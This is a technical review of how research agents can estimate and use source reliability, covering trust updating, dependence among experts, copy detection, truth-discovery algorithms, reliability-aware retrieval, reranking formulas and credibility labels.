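Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being reliable (t = 0.6), and an unreliable source says yes half the time whether or not the claim is true (a = 0.5). If the source says yes to a claim that had a 10% chance of being true, trust in the source falls to 23% and the claim's probability rises to 31%. If the claim had an 80% chance, trust rises to 71%. But unreliable writers on some subjects may say yes nine times in ten, as they may well do about supplements. In that case, a yes to even the 80% claim lowers trust slightly, to 57%, because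 a plausible statement is weak evidence of reliability when careless writers would make it too.

Further independent sources can restore the trust that the first one lost. If a second source of the same kind also supports the 10% claim, the claim's probability rises to 64% and trust in each source recovers to 48%. A third supporting source raises the claim's probability to 88% and trust to 66%, above its starting level.

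Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can sometimes make an unlikely story more credible than they would make a likely one. One way to get this result is to assume that a randomiser's chance of picking a story equals the story's chance of being true. With t at 0.6, one witness raises a 1% story to 60% and a 30% story to 72%, but two witnesses raise them to 99.6% and 94%. As with the footbridge, this happens because two people who are making things up will hardly ever make up the same odd thing. The effect doesn't hold if the second witness read the first one's account.

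It is less clear that an agent should keep revising its trust this way after every report. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports from one source, whose true accuracy they varied from 0 to 100%. The agents began with a trust of about two-thirds. Those that revised their trust after every report judged the claim hardly any better than an agent that never revised it. None of them judged well when the source was usually wrong, because once an agent began to believe the false reports, each new one looked like confirmation.

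Revising step by step also makes the order of the reports matter, even when the evidence is the same. With the numbers above and even odds on the claim at the start, the agent ends up 73% sure of the claim if a source says yes, yes and then no, but 69% sure if it says no, yes and then yes. Bovens and Hartmann's full model, which uses all three reports at once, gives 50% for either order, since a perfectly reliable source would never contradict itself.

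Judging a source by the plausibility of its claims can also be circular. An agent with a mistaken belief will lower its rating of a source that could have corrected it, then use that rating to dismiss the source's later claims. An implausible claim is a fair reason to trust a source less if the agent has good independent grounds for thinking the claim implausible. If the claim merely conflicts with what the model learned in training, the agent would do better to look for evidence on the claim and leave the source's rating unchanged until the question is settled.

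### How much a second expert adds

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to know how many other experts take each side.

Goldman doubts that numbers alone can justify the choice. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no support if all four heard it from the same place. Even if the guru, and therefore every follower, is right 90% of the time, a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers.

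The formal argument splits the evidence from two experts, X and Y, into what X contributes and what Y adds. Once X has said yes, Y's yes multiplies the odds by

P(Y says yes | X says yes, claim true) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, claim false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman then shows that Y can add nothing even without following blindly. If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is again 1, and Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. The blogger who copies half the time only narrowly passes this test, agreeing with X 85% of the time when X is right and 65% when X is wrong.

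Y can pass this test by investigating separately, like a second eyewitness, or by examining X's reasons and being ready to reject them. The second way can be worth almost as much as the first. Suppose a blogger starts from a press release, always repeats true claims and catches half the false ones. The blogger is then twice as likely to repeat a claim if it is true than if it is false, a ratio of 2. For a blogger with a reliability of 0.7 who never saw the press release, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The value of a copier's agreement therefore depends on whether the copier would have noticed a mistake.

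Goldman accepts that near-unanimity among experts who criticise each other's work can be good evidence. When opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on each other. Goldman also rejects the suggestion that a novice may presume experts are independent until there is evidence otherwise, because people in the same field often learn from the same third party.

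Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, which affects how people should treat rumours. The guru example is open to question because followers usually pick their guru, and if they pick with any skill, the size of the following is some evidence of the guru's reliability.

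Jennifer Lackey took the objection further in 2013, in an argument that Barnett sets out and answers. Lackey argues that if someone who copies another person's opinion checks the answer, or at least checks that its author is trustworthy, the copier's agreement is worth something. If the copier merely repeats the opinion, the agreement is worthless because the copier is irrational and so not the original thinker's equal. In either case, Lackey argues, nobody needs a principle that dependent opinions count for nothing.

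Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is careful and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how the birds strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. One person goes by head movements, which also works 90% of the time. They all look at the same chicken, and the millions say it is male while the one person says it is female. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female. The millions are rational and accurate, but their verdict counts only once because everyone who correctly applies the same method to the same chicken gets the same answer.

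Barnett concludes from this that a second opinion, copied or not, adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. When two people who are each right five times in six agree on a claim, it is 83% likely to be true if their opinions are fully dependent and 96% likely if they are independent. Similarly, a person who asks three friends and adopts the majority view may be more reliable than any one of them, but adds nothing for somebody who has already heard all three. An overview article likewise adds nothing for an agent that has just read the pages it sums up.

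Agreement between two sources can be even stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. Barnett describes two people who are each strong where the other is weak, so they almost never make the same mistake. When they agree, they are almost certainly right. A supplement's manufacturer and its fiercest critic may be such a pair, if each is quick to spot the errors the other would make.

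Barnett's test largely reconciles the two sides. Lackey is right that a copier's decision to trust a source can be evidence, but the evidence is the copier's favourable judgement, so the copied sentence adds nothing if the agent already knows that the copier vetted and approved the source. The remaining disagreement is about how often a given copier would have refused to repeat a falsehood, which is a factual question. A specialist journal reporting on a trial might have refused fairly often. A blogger who posts every press release would never have refused, and in that case Goldman's conclusion holds in full.

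### Signs that sources share an origin

An agent can rarely ask a blogger where a claim came from, so it has to infer copying from the pages. False stories spread through copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second United Airlines bankruptcy that never happened.

Shared errors are the strongest sign that one source copied another. Dong and colleagues reason that a question has one right answer but usually many wrong ones, so careful writers working separately tend to agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake. If two sites each have a 70% chance of being right, and a question has nine equally likely wrong answers, sites working separately will give the same right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 1% of the time. If one always copies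 the other, the figures are 70% and 30%. A shared right answer is only 1.4 times as likely under copying, but a shared wrong answer is 30 times as likely. To use this evidence, the agent has to know that the answer is wrong, which is easiest with a misspelt name, an impossible dose or a study credited to the wrong university. A popular misconception is much weaker evidence of copying, because two writers can easily repeat it independently.

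Shared wording is easier to detect, and a long identical passage is strong evidence of copying unless both writers are quoting a law or a study's abstract. The absence of shared wording is only weak evidence of independence, because a blogger can reword a press release in minutes. Comparing content as well as wording helps. If three blogs describe the same two trials out of eight, in the same order, and all leave out the side effects, the bloggers probably used the same text.

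Publication dates can suggest copying or rule it out. A claim that was online before a press release can't have been copied from it. A cluster of articles within a day or two of the release suggests copying, since separate investigations seldom finish on the same day. A cluster after an earthquake is much weaker evidence of copying, because independent reporters all had the same reason to write. Publishers also change the date on a page when they update it, so an archived copy is better evidence of when a claim appeared than the date at the top of the page.

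Shared citations are the clearest sign that sources depend on each other, and an agent that traces claims back to their origin will already have a record of them. They don't always mean full dependence. Two teams of reviewers who analyse the same eight trials will both be affected by any fraud in those trials, but each may catch the other's mistakes in reading them. A shared funder can also make sources dependent, even if they have no text in common. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Five favourable studies paid for by one company are therefore much weaker evidence than five with separate funders.

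Once the agent has found the links between sources, it can group them. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members influence each other, working out each bloc's best answer and reliability, and giving each bloc a single log-odds weight. They expect this to be a very good approximation as long as the ties between blocs are weak. In the supplement example, the three blogs based on one press release form one bloc with a weight of 0.85, and the regulator forms another.

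The agent will often be unsure whether the blogs copied each other, but it may not need to be sure. Four independent blogs outweigh the regulator, but if there is even a 9% chance that each of the other three copied the first, the regulator outweighs them. If that chance is 50%, it takes nine blogs to outweigh the regulator.

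## Estimating reliability from past accuracy and agreement

Log-odds weights require each source's reliability, which the examples so far have assumed. A builder can estimate it by checking the source's earlier claims against known answers. Without known answers, an algorithm can estimate it from how often the source agrees with others. This takes much less work, but it can fail badly when sources copy each other.

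### Scoring a track record

The simplest estimate is the share of a source's checked claims that turned out to be true. With few claims, this is too extreme. A source that got five out of five right would have a reliability of 1 and an infinite weight. The usual remedy, called smoothing, adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one:

smoothed reliability = (right + 1) / (checked + 2)

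A source that gets five out of five right then scores 6/7, or 0.86. This method pulls every score towards 0.5, which is a poor starting point for a source such as a regulator. A builder who already has a prior rating for the source can pull the score towards that rating instead. If a prior rating of 0.9 counts as ten imaginary claims, nine of them right, a source that then gets four out of five right scores 13/15, or 0.87.

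A builder can score each subject separately in the same way. Suppose a newspaper got 90 of 100 checked claims right overall but only two of four in medicine. If the overall record counts as ten imaginary claims, nine of them right, the medical score is (9 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 0.79. As the builder checks more medical claims, the overall record affects this score less.

A builder needs to check about 900 claims to estimate a reliability of 0.70 to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. In the supplement example, an error of that size was enough to reverse the answer.

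Scores also go out of date. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, followed 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight-status sites for a month each in 2011. For about 60% of the sites, daily accuracy had a standard deviation of less than five percentage points. But one stock site had stopped refreshing its data on June 1, and its accuracy in July was 6%. Bloomberg scored 83%, perhaps because it defined some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently from the sites that supplied the reference answers. A builder should check a few of a source's apparent errors before lowering its score, because some may be differences of definition.

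### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", which weights experts by their answers to calibration questions. Experts estimate the unknown quantities of interest and also answer these calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers the organisers know. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets two scores, which combine into a weight.

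The calibration score measures whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert said they would. If an expert gives ten ranges, claims a 90% chance that each contains the true value, and only five do, the expert is overconfident. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range, such as one dollar to a trillion dollars for the cost of a bridge, is almost certain to be right but tells you very little.

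*Expert Elicitation* covers 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, although the organisers had presumably picked them for their expertise. Overall, weighting experts by performance produced more accurate and more informative combined judgments than weighting them equally. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

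That count overstates the method's advantage, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Suppose ten equally good experts each answer ten yes-or-no questions with a 70% chance of being right. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right, and performance weights would reward that person for luck. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores them on others. Cooke (2013) recounts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that several researchers have tried this since Delft University of Technology published its database of studies in 2008. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and found that both Cooke's weights and equal weights did significantly better than following the best expert. Performance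 weights probably beat equal weights, but by less than 32 out of 33 suggests, and a builder with only a handful of test questions shouldn't expect much from them.

For a research agent, the test questions can be old claims that have since been settled. To rate a supplement blog, for example, a builder could look up what it had published about ten other supplements before large trials showed whether they worked.

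### Guess, score, reweight, repeat

Often too few claims have known answers to measure each source's accuracy directly. Truth discovery methods then estimate the answers and the sources' reliabilities together. A basic version starts by treating the majority answer to each question as true. It scores each source by how often it matches those answers, turns the scores into weights, and takes a new, weighted vote. It repeats the scoring and voting until the answers stop changing.

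Suppose sources A, B and C answer five yes-or-no questions. All three agree on two, C disagrees with the others on two, and B disagrees with the others on one. A therefore matches the majority five times, B four times and C three times. The left half of the table shows the smoothed scores and log-odds weights.

| Source | Matches | Score | Weight | Matches if B and C copy | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
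| A | 5 | 6/7 | 1.79 | 3 | 4/7 | 0.29 |
| B | 4 | 5/7 | 0.92 | 5 | 6/7 | 1.79 |
| C | 3 | 4/7 | 0.29 | 5 | 6/7 | 1.79 |

A now outweighs B and C together, 1.79 to 1.20, so if A answers yes to a sixth question and the others answer no, the weighted vote is yes.

Five questions are too few to rely on, though. If the sixth question had been in the original batch, the first vote would have counted it against A. A and B would then have scored 6/8 each and C 5/8. With the same answers from every source, B and C would have outweighed A by 1.61 to 1.10, and the answer would have been no.

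Copying does more damage. Suppose instead that A is right all five times, while B and C copy each other and share two errors. B and C form the majority on those two questions, so the algorithm marks A wrong twice and the copiers right every time (right half of the table). The wrong answers had a two-to-one majority in the first vote. In the second, they lead by 3.58 to 0.29, which gives them a confidence of 96%, and further rounds change nothing. Without reweighting, an agent would have made the same two mistakes, but it would not have rated A as its worst source.

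If the answers to all five questions were known, A would score 6/7 and the copiers 4/7 each, and A would win. If only one of the two disputed answers were known, all three sources would score 5/7, and the two copiers would still outvote A on the other disputed question.

### From Dawid and Skene to Knowledge-Based Trust

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential version of this loop in 1979. As Berti-Equille (2026) describes it in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, their method treats each source as a noisy annotator and estimates its error rates. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the correct answers and the error rates. The estimated answers are probabilities, so a near-tie affects a source's estimated error rates less than a unanimous vote does.

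The full method also gives a source a separate error rate for each possible true answer, which helps with sources like the blogger who praises everything. Suppose the blogger praised all ten of the settled supplements, and three of them worked. The smoothed score is 4/12, so the blogger's praise for another supplement would count as evidence that it doesn't work, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. With separate rates, the smoothed rate of praise is 4/5 for supplements that work and 8/9 for those that don't. The ratio is then 0.9, so the praise correctly counts for almost nothing.

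TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2007, counts similar answers as partial support for each other. This helps when one site shortens a name that another spells out. But Dong and colleagues object that it takes the probability of an answer to be the chance that at least one of its supporters is right, and ignores the sources that disagree. Three blogs with a reliability of 0.7 would make a claim 97% likely, even if the regulator contradicted it. Yin and colleagues noticed this overconfidence and added a factor to reduce it.

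Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) scaled the loop up to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 systems to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, then estimated which facts were true and which pages were accurate. Their main addition was to separate a page's own errors from errors in reading it, which were far more common. In their example, five extraction programs read eight pages and reported "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each as Barack Obama's nationality, although four of the pages gave the USA and only two gave Kenya. Their model can infer this because three of the programs mostly agree with each other, while the other two produce most of the stray answers. Research agents need the same separation, because if a language model misreports a page, as gpt-5 often did in the citations that Seo and colleagues collected, a simple scoring system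 would count the error against the publisher.

Small samples were a problem even at this scale, since 74% of the web addresses supplied fewer than five facts. The researchers pooled pages from the same site when those pages had too few facts to score separately.

The resulting scores had little to do with popularity. The team checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Most of the high scorers that failed the check had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi, and accuracy on easy facts is a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones.

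The model improved more from using known answers than from handling extraction errors better. Separating extraction errors from the sources' own errors cut the average squared error of its probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting with source scores based on Freebase, a public database of facts, cut it further, to 0.054. Freebase also supplied most of the test answers, so this second gain may be overstated.

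### Finding the copiers

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues did not try to detect copying, which they considered an unsolved problem for billions of sources. Dong and colleagues had already built it into the loop for smaller collections in 2009. Their method compares every pair of sources, looking mainly for shared errors. With the settings they used for a test on bookshops, the formula for the odds that one source copies the other comes to

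0.25 × 1.2^(shared right answers) × 400^(shared wrong answers) × 0.2^(disagreements)

The settings are a 20% chance that two sources are linked before anyone compares them, a copier that copies 80% of its answers, a 20% error rate for sources, and 100 possible wrong answers per question. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so the 400 shrinks to 4.2. For B and C in the earlier example, the formula gives an 88% probability of copying if the algorithm has correctly identified the two wrong answers, but only 38% if it treats them as right.

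Detecting copiers therefore depends on identifying errors, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. In the first round it allows for each shared answer being either right or wrong, because otherwise a much-copied source could win the vote and its errors would be accepted as true. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is entirely right, and two of the others copy a third. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of these errors, and weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the last one in the fourth round.

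The bookshop test used author lists from 877 online shops for 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. A simple majority got 71% of the author lists right. Allowing only for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing only for copying raised it to 83%, the same as TruthFinder. Allowing for both gave 87%, and also counting similar answers as partial support gave 89%. Being copied was no sign of accuracy, since a simple vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most got just 58% right.

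Removing copies can also help. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites that shared data, mostly because one site displayed another's logo, search form or results. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 86.4% to 92.7%. The gain was smaller for stock prices, from 90.8% to 92.3%, partly because the largest group of copiers had accurate data. Li and colleagues also compared many truth discovery methods and found that none was consistently best. Wrong information about reliability or copying could make the results worse.

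When sources are weighted by their accuracy, a dishonest source can give its false claims more influence by being accurate about everything else. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues found that 1,000 false sources that copied each other completely could not change any answers, but four could if they copied only 80% of the time and were otherwise accurate.

### RA-RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to language models in a system called reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG). The model answers a set of test questions several times, each time using documents from only one source. A filter discards answers that the documents don't support, and a second program groups answers that mean the same thing. The usual loop of voting and scoring then estimates each source's reliability r.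 With N sources, each source gets a weight of Nr − 1, so a source that is only as accurate as a random pick from N answers gets a weight of zero. When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until four have given an answer, then takes a weighted vote.

The researchers built their test sources from three public question sets, using 200 questions from each to estimate reliability and 1,400 for testing. In the harshest version, good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on the Natural Questions set, using nine sources and the small model Llama 3 8B.

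| Bad sources | Standard RAG | Simple majority | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a system given the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. In most of these tests, it also beat Robust RAG and Self-RAG, which don't estimate source reliability.

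However, the test sources erred independently. The researchers generated nine wrong answers to each question, and a source giving a wrong answer picked one of them at random. With seven bad sources, the true answer therefore gets about 1.5 votes per question on average, while each wrong answer gets about 0.4. The algorithm can identify the good sources because they agree with each other more often than the bad ones do. If the seven bad sources had all copied the same wrong answers, those answers would have received nearly four votes per question, and the algorithm would probably have scored the bad sources highest.

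Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, checking their claims against articles from Google News. The method estimated their reliabilities at 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, while human fact-checking gave 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. This is encouraging, but fact-checkers had already covered many of these claims, so the search may sometimes have returned their verdicts. The politicians' figures are also based on claims that the website PolitiFact chose to check, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the politicians' other statements are.

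Later systems estimate reliability from other clues, without rating every source by hand. *CrEst* (2025) scores the credibility of each retrieved document without human labels and reports better answers than standard RAG. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses feedback and the relations between documents to spread trust from one document to another. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) has language models merge conflicting records directly. This includes cases where several values are true, such as a book with more than one author, where simple voting tends to do worse.

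### When the sources are language models

A builder who takes a vote among several language models is relying on unusually dependent sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

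In November 2026, Berti-Equille published a test of truth discovery on such sources. The 13 agents ran on small open models, and six of them were variants of Llama 3.2, the weakest of the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On 160 of those questions, a simple majority vote was right 62.4% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method scored 50.0%, TruthFinder 52.5%, and the 2009 method that combines accuracy with copy detection 53.0%. Dawid and Skene's method gave the same answer as the Llama group on 98.8% of the questions, and the group was right on only 47%. The method also tended to rank less accurate agents higher, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between estimated and true accuracy. On simulated agents that erred independently, it scored 99.2%, compared with 97.8% for the majority vote.

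Berti-Equille proposes dividing each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same model, so that the six Llama agents together count as about one. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. Grouping agents by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, worked equally well. Both approaches avoid a problem with the 2009 method, which looks for shared errors but misses them when the copiers' votes determine which answers count as errors.

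The correction can also make results worse. It beat the majority vote on MMLU 98% of the time when the largest group in a random selection of agents was weaker than the others, but lost 84% of the time when that group was the most accurate, because it discarded good votes. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for distinguishing these situations without known answers, and neither worked.

Picking whichever agent did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the corrected vote. It also beat every method of combining agents on two of the other three question sets. Feeding known answers into the loop changed accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions by at most 0.1 percentage points.

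Twenty questions were enough because the agents' accuracies on MMLU ranged widely, from 43% to 83%. Twenty questions would not reliably separate a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. Sources on the web also leave many questions unanswered. The airport websites that Li and colleagues studied were 94% accurate on average, but each covered only about 3% of the flight data. An agent that picked the best airport site would still need other sources for nearly every flight. It would do better to test the sites on questions with known answers, drop the worst ones, and then count sites that share a data supplier as one.

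## Building reliability ratings into the agent

Once an agent has ratings for its sources, its builder has to decide where to apply them. A program can use the ratings to remove or reorder pages before the model reads them. The builder can also show the ratings beside the pages, change how much attention the model gives each page, train the model to prefer better sources, or have a separate model vet each page. Removing and reordering pages uses the fewest resources, but mistakes at that stage are the hardest to undo because the model can't reconsider a page it never saw.

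### Filtering

A filter drops every page rated below a threshold. It needs no other information, and it saves money because the model reads less. In the supplement example, a threshold of 0.8 would leave only the regulator's review. The agent would answer no, but it couldn't tell the user that three blogs disagree.

If a page has no rating, the builder can drop it, which turns the filter into an allowlist, or keep it, which lets in any content farm too new to have a rating. The filter also removes good pages that have undeservedly low ratings.

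The effect of removing a document depends on the question. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) removed low-rated documents before ChatGPT read them. Its accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 57.9% to 76.9%, probably because the filter removed outdated articles. Accuracy fell from 19.4% to 15.0% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, because losing one document can remove a fact needed for the answer.

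### Multiplying similarity by the rating

Reranking keeps all the pages at first but reorders them, and the model reads only those at the top. Many search systems score a page by cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers representing the query and the page, and which can't exceed 1. The simplest way to bring in reliability is to multiply:

score = similarity × prior rating

Suppose a blog has a similarity of 0.82 and a rating of 0.5, while an official page has a similarity of 0.60 and a rating of 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the blog 0.41 and the official page 0.54, so the official page moves ahead. The calculation takes very little compute, but the search has to return more pages than the model will read, or the model will get the same pages in a different order.

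The formula penalizes low-rated sources more than it appears to. To outrank the official page, a blog rated 0.5 would need a similarity score of 1.08, which is 1.8 times the page's score. Similarity can't exceed 1, so no blog with that rating can outrank the page, however well it answers the question.

The result also depends on the scale of the similarity score. Some systems stretch the scores so that the least similar page found gets 0 and the most similar gets 1. If the original scores ran from 0.55 to 0.85, the blog's similarity becomes 0.90 and the official page's 0.17. Multiplying by the ratings gives the blog 0.45 and the official page 0.15, so the blog now ranks higher, though only the scale has changed. Some ranking models produce negative scores, which cause a worse problem. If two pages both score −2, the one rated 0.9 ends up at −1.8 and the one rated 0.5 at −1.0, so the less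 reliable page ranks higher.

Relevant specialist pages are the most likely to be ranked too low. Suppose a statistician who ran a trial of the supplement describes it on a blog. The page has a similarity of 0.95, but the system gives it the usual blog rating of 0.5, so it scores 0.475. Five official pages about blood pressure in general have a similarity of only 0.55, but with a rating of 0.9 they score 0.495 each. A model that reads the top five pages will miss the only one about the trial. A builder could prevent this by reserving one or two places for the most similar pages, whatever their ratings.

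Another option is to add the two numbers instead of multiplying them, as *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) proposes:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × rating

The builder chooses α, which sets how much similarity counts. In the first example, the blog ranks higher if α is above about 0.65. Adding the same amount to every similarity no longer changes the order, though multiplying them all by the same number still can. But a reliable page on the wrong subject can rank well. With α at 0.5, an official page with a similarity of zero still scores 0.45, whereas multiplying similarity by reliability would give it zero.

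Both formulas need a number for unrated pages. One approach is to estimate it from pages that do have ratings. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* chooses trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that keep these penalties small:

- (τ₁ − τ₂)² for two documents that support each other or come from the same source
- (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other

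An unrated page that contradicts one rated 0.9 therefore gets a score near 0.1, and one that supports it gets a score near 0.9. The system computes the scores in advance, so they add little work when a user asks a question. The researchers reported that it gave better answers than its competitors, but on two of the three question sets they had to invent the publishers, and they put true and false documents into separate groups. One correct rating is therefore stronger evidence about the rest of the group than it would be with real publishers.

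Reranking also determines only which pages the model reads. If a blog and a regulator's review are both in the top five, the model may give them equal weight.

### The July 2026 reranking study

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested the multiplication formula on 120 health documents. They set the ratings by hand according to source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Documents of unknown type got 0.35, less than the 0.40 for users' posts, so an unidentified specialist site would start with a lower rating than a forum comment.

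For each of ten queries, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6, an increase in precision from 0.48 to 0.72.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the design of the test. The researchers write that they judged relevance by topic and independently of source type. In that case, multiplying by a source type's rating could improve precision only if the highly rated types in this collection were on topic more often. But source type may have influenced the judging. An optional part of the system raises a type's rating after a query if the type "matches expected relevant types", which suggests that the researchers had decided in advance which types ought to be relevant. If so, they used source type both to rank the documents and to score the ranking, which guaranteed some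 improvement.

A further test fits this suspicion. On four of the queries, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.55 with ratings that differed by at most 0.25, and to 0.80 with ratings that differed by up to 0.65. The more the ranking depended on source type, the better it matched the relevance judgements. This would also happen if the better sources in the collection were more on topic, and the published figures can't show which explanation is right.

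The researchers had also planted ten misleading documents, all of low-rated types. These should have been easy to push down, but their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell on four queries, stayed the same on four and rose on two. Even if the main test included these documents and counted them as irrelevant, the drop in their share would explain at most 0.2 of the 1.2 extra relevant documents per query.

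The study shows that the formula changes which documents a model would read, but it doesn't show that the answers improve, because no model wrote any answers. A better test would have judges decide whether each document answers the query correctly without seeing who published it, and then compare the final answers. It would also need far more than ten queries.

### Labels in the prompt

A builder can instead keep every page and print its reliability rating beside it. A label might read "reliability: low" or give the source's record, as Shapira and colleagues did with a sentence telling models what percentage of earlier questions a source had got right. Labels add a few words per page and work with models that the builder can't modify. Unrated pages can be labelled "not rated". Because the model still has the text, it may detect a wrong label, but it may also ignore a correct one.

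Recent models respond to labels, but not strongly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a search tool whose results had been rewritten to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and two other leading models, tested on fewer questions, repeated it about half the time.

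Adding details about the source and its reliability reduced these errors modestly. Simple "Low" and "High" labels worked somewhat better, and "Low" helped with every model tested. Instructions to verify the results gave the best overall balance, since they reduced errors and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were right. This was a hard test for labels because the rewritten results apparently included no page with the right answer. The list of trusted domains in the Icelandic service's prompt had a similarly modest effect.

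Coarse labels may also be better than precise ones. When Pan and colleagues replaced three levels of credibility with a scale from 0 to 9, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons. The models tested were from 2023, and newer ones may handle numbers better, but few builders have ratings precise enough to need ten levels.

### Training a model to use labels

*The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, suggests why labels have a limited effect. Models learn from text with no information about where each document came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Training models on text with the web address attached might help, and some researchers have tried this with small models.

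Pan and colleagues used a cheaper method, credibility-aware generation, which teaches already trained models to use credibility labels. They began with existing questions and documents and labelled each document or sentence as high, medium or low credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models by training them further on about 15,000 of these examples.

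The training labels measured only how well a text matched the question. For testing, the researchers combined relevance with age and source reliability:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is the relevance level and S the reliability level, both from 1 to 3. T is the document's age at the time of the question, and the brackets mean rounding down. A highly relevant article from an excellent source drops from 3 to 1 if it is twice as old as the threshold. Because the formula takes the lower of R and S, high relevance can't make up for an unreliable source.

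One test used multiple-choice news questions for which three-quarters of the documents were fake. The small Llama 2 model answered 18% correctly without reliability labels and 21% with them, both below the 25% expected from guessing. After training, it answered 44% correctly. The much stronger ChatGPT improved from 23% to 41% with labels alone, so the benefit of training may shrink as models improve.

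Some of the gain probably came from learning to write explanations. The comparison model was trained on the same questions but without labels or explanations, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. When ChatGPT was given labels and told to reason about the documents and their credibility, it scored 45%, slightly more than the trained Llama model. Models of late 2026 often reason at length before answering, so they might get much of the benefit without special training.

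Wrong labels still reduce accuracy after training. Replacing the search system's labels with perfect ones raised the small model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points across three sets of questions. This gain overstates what better ratings could achieve, because the perfect labels marked the passages that contained the evidence for the answer.

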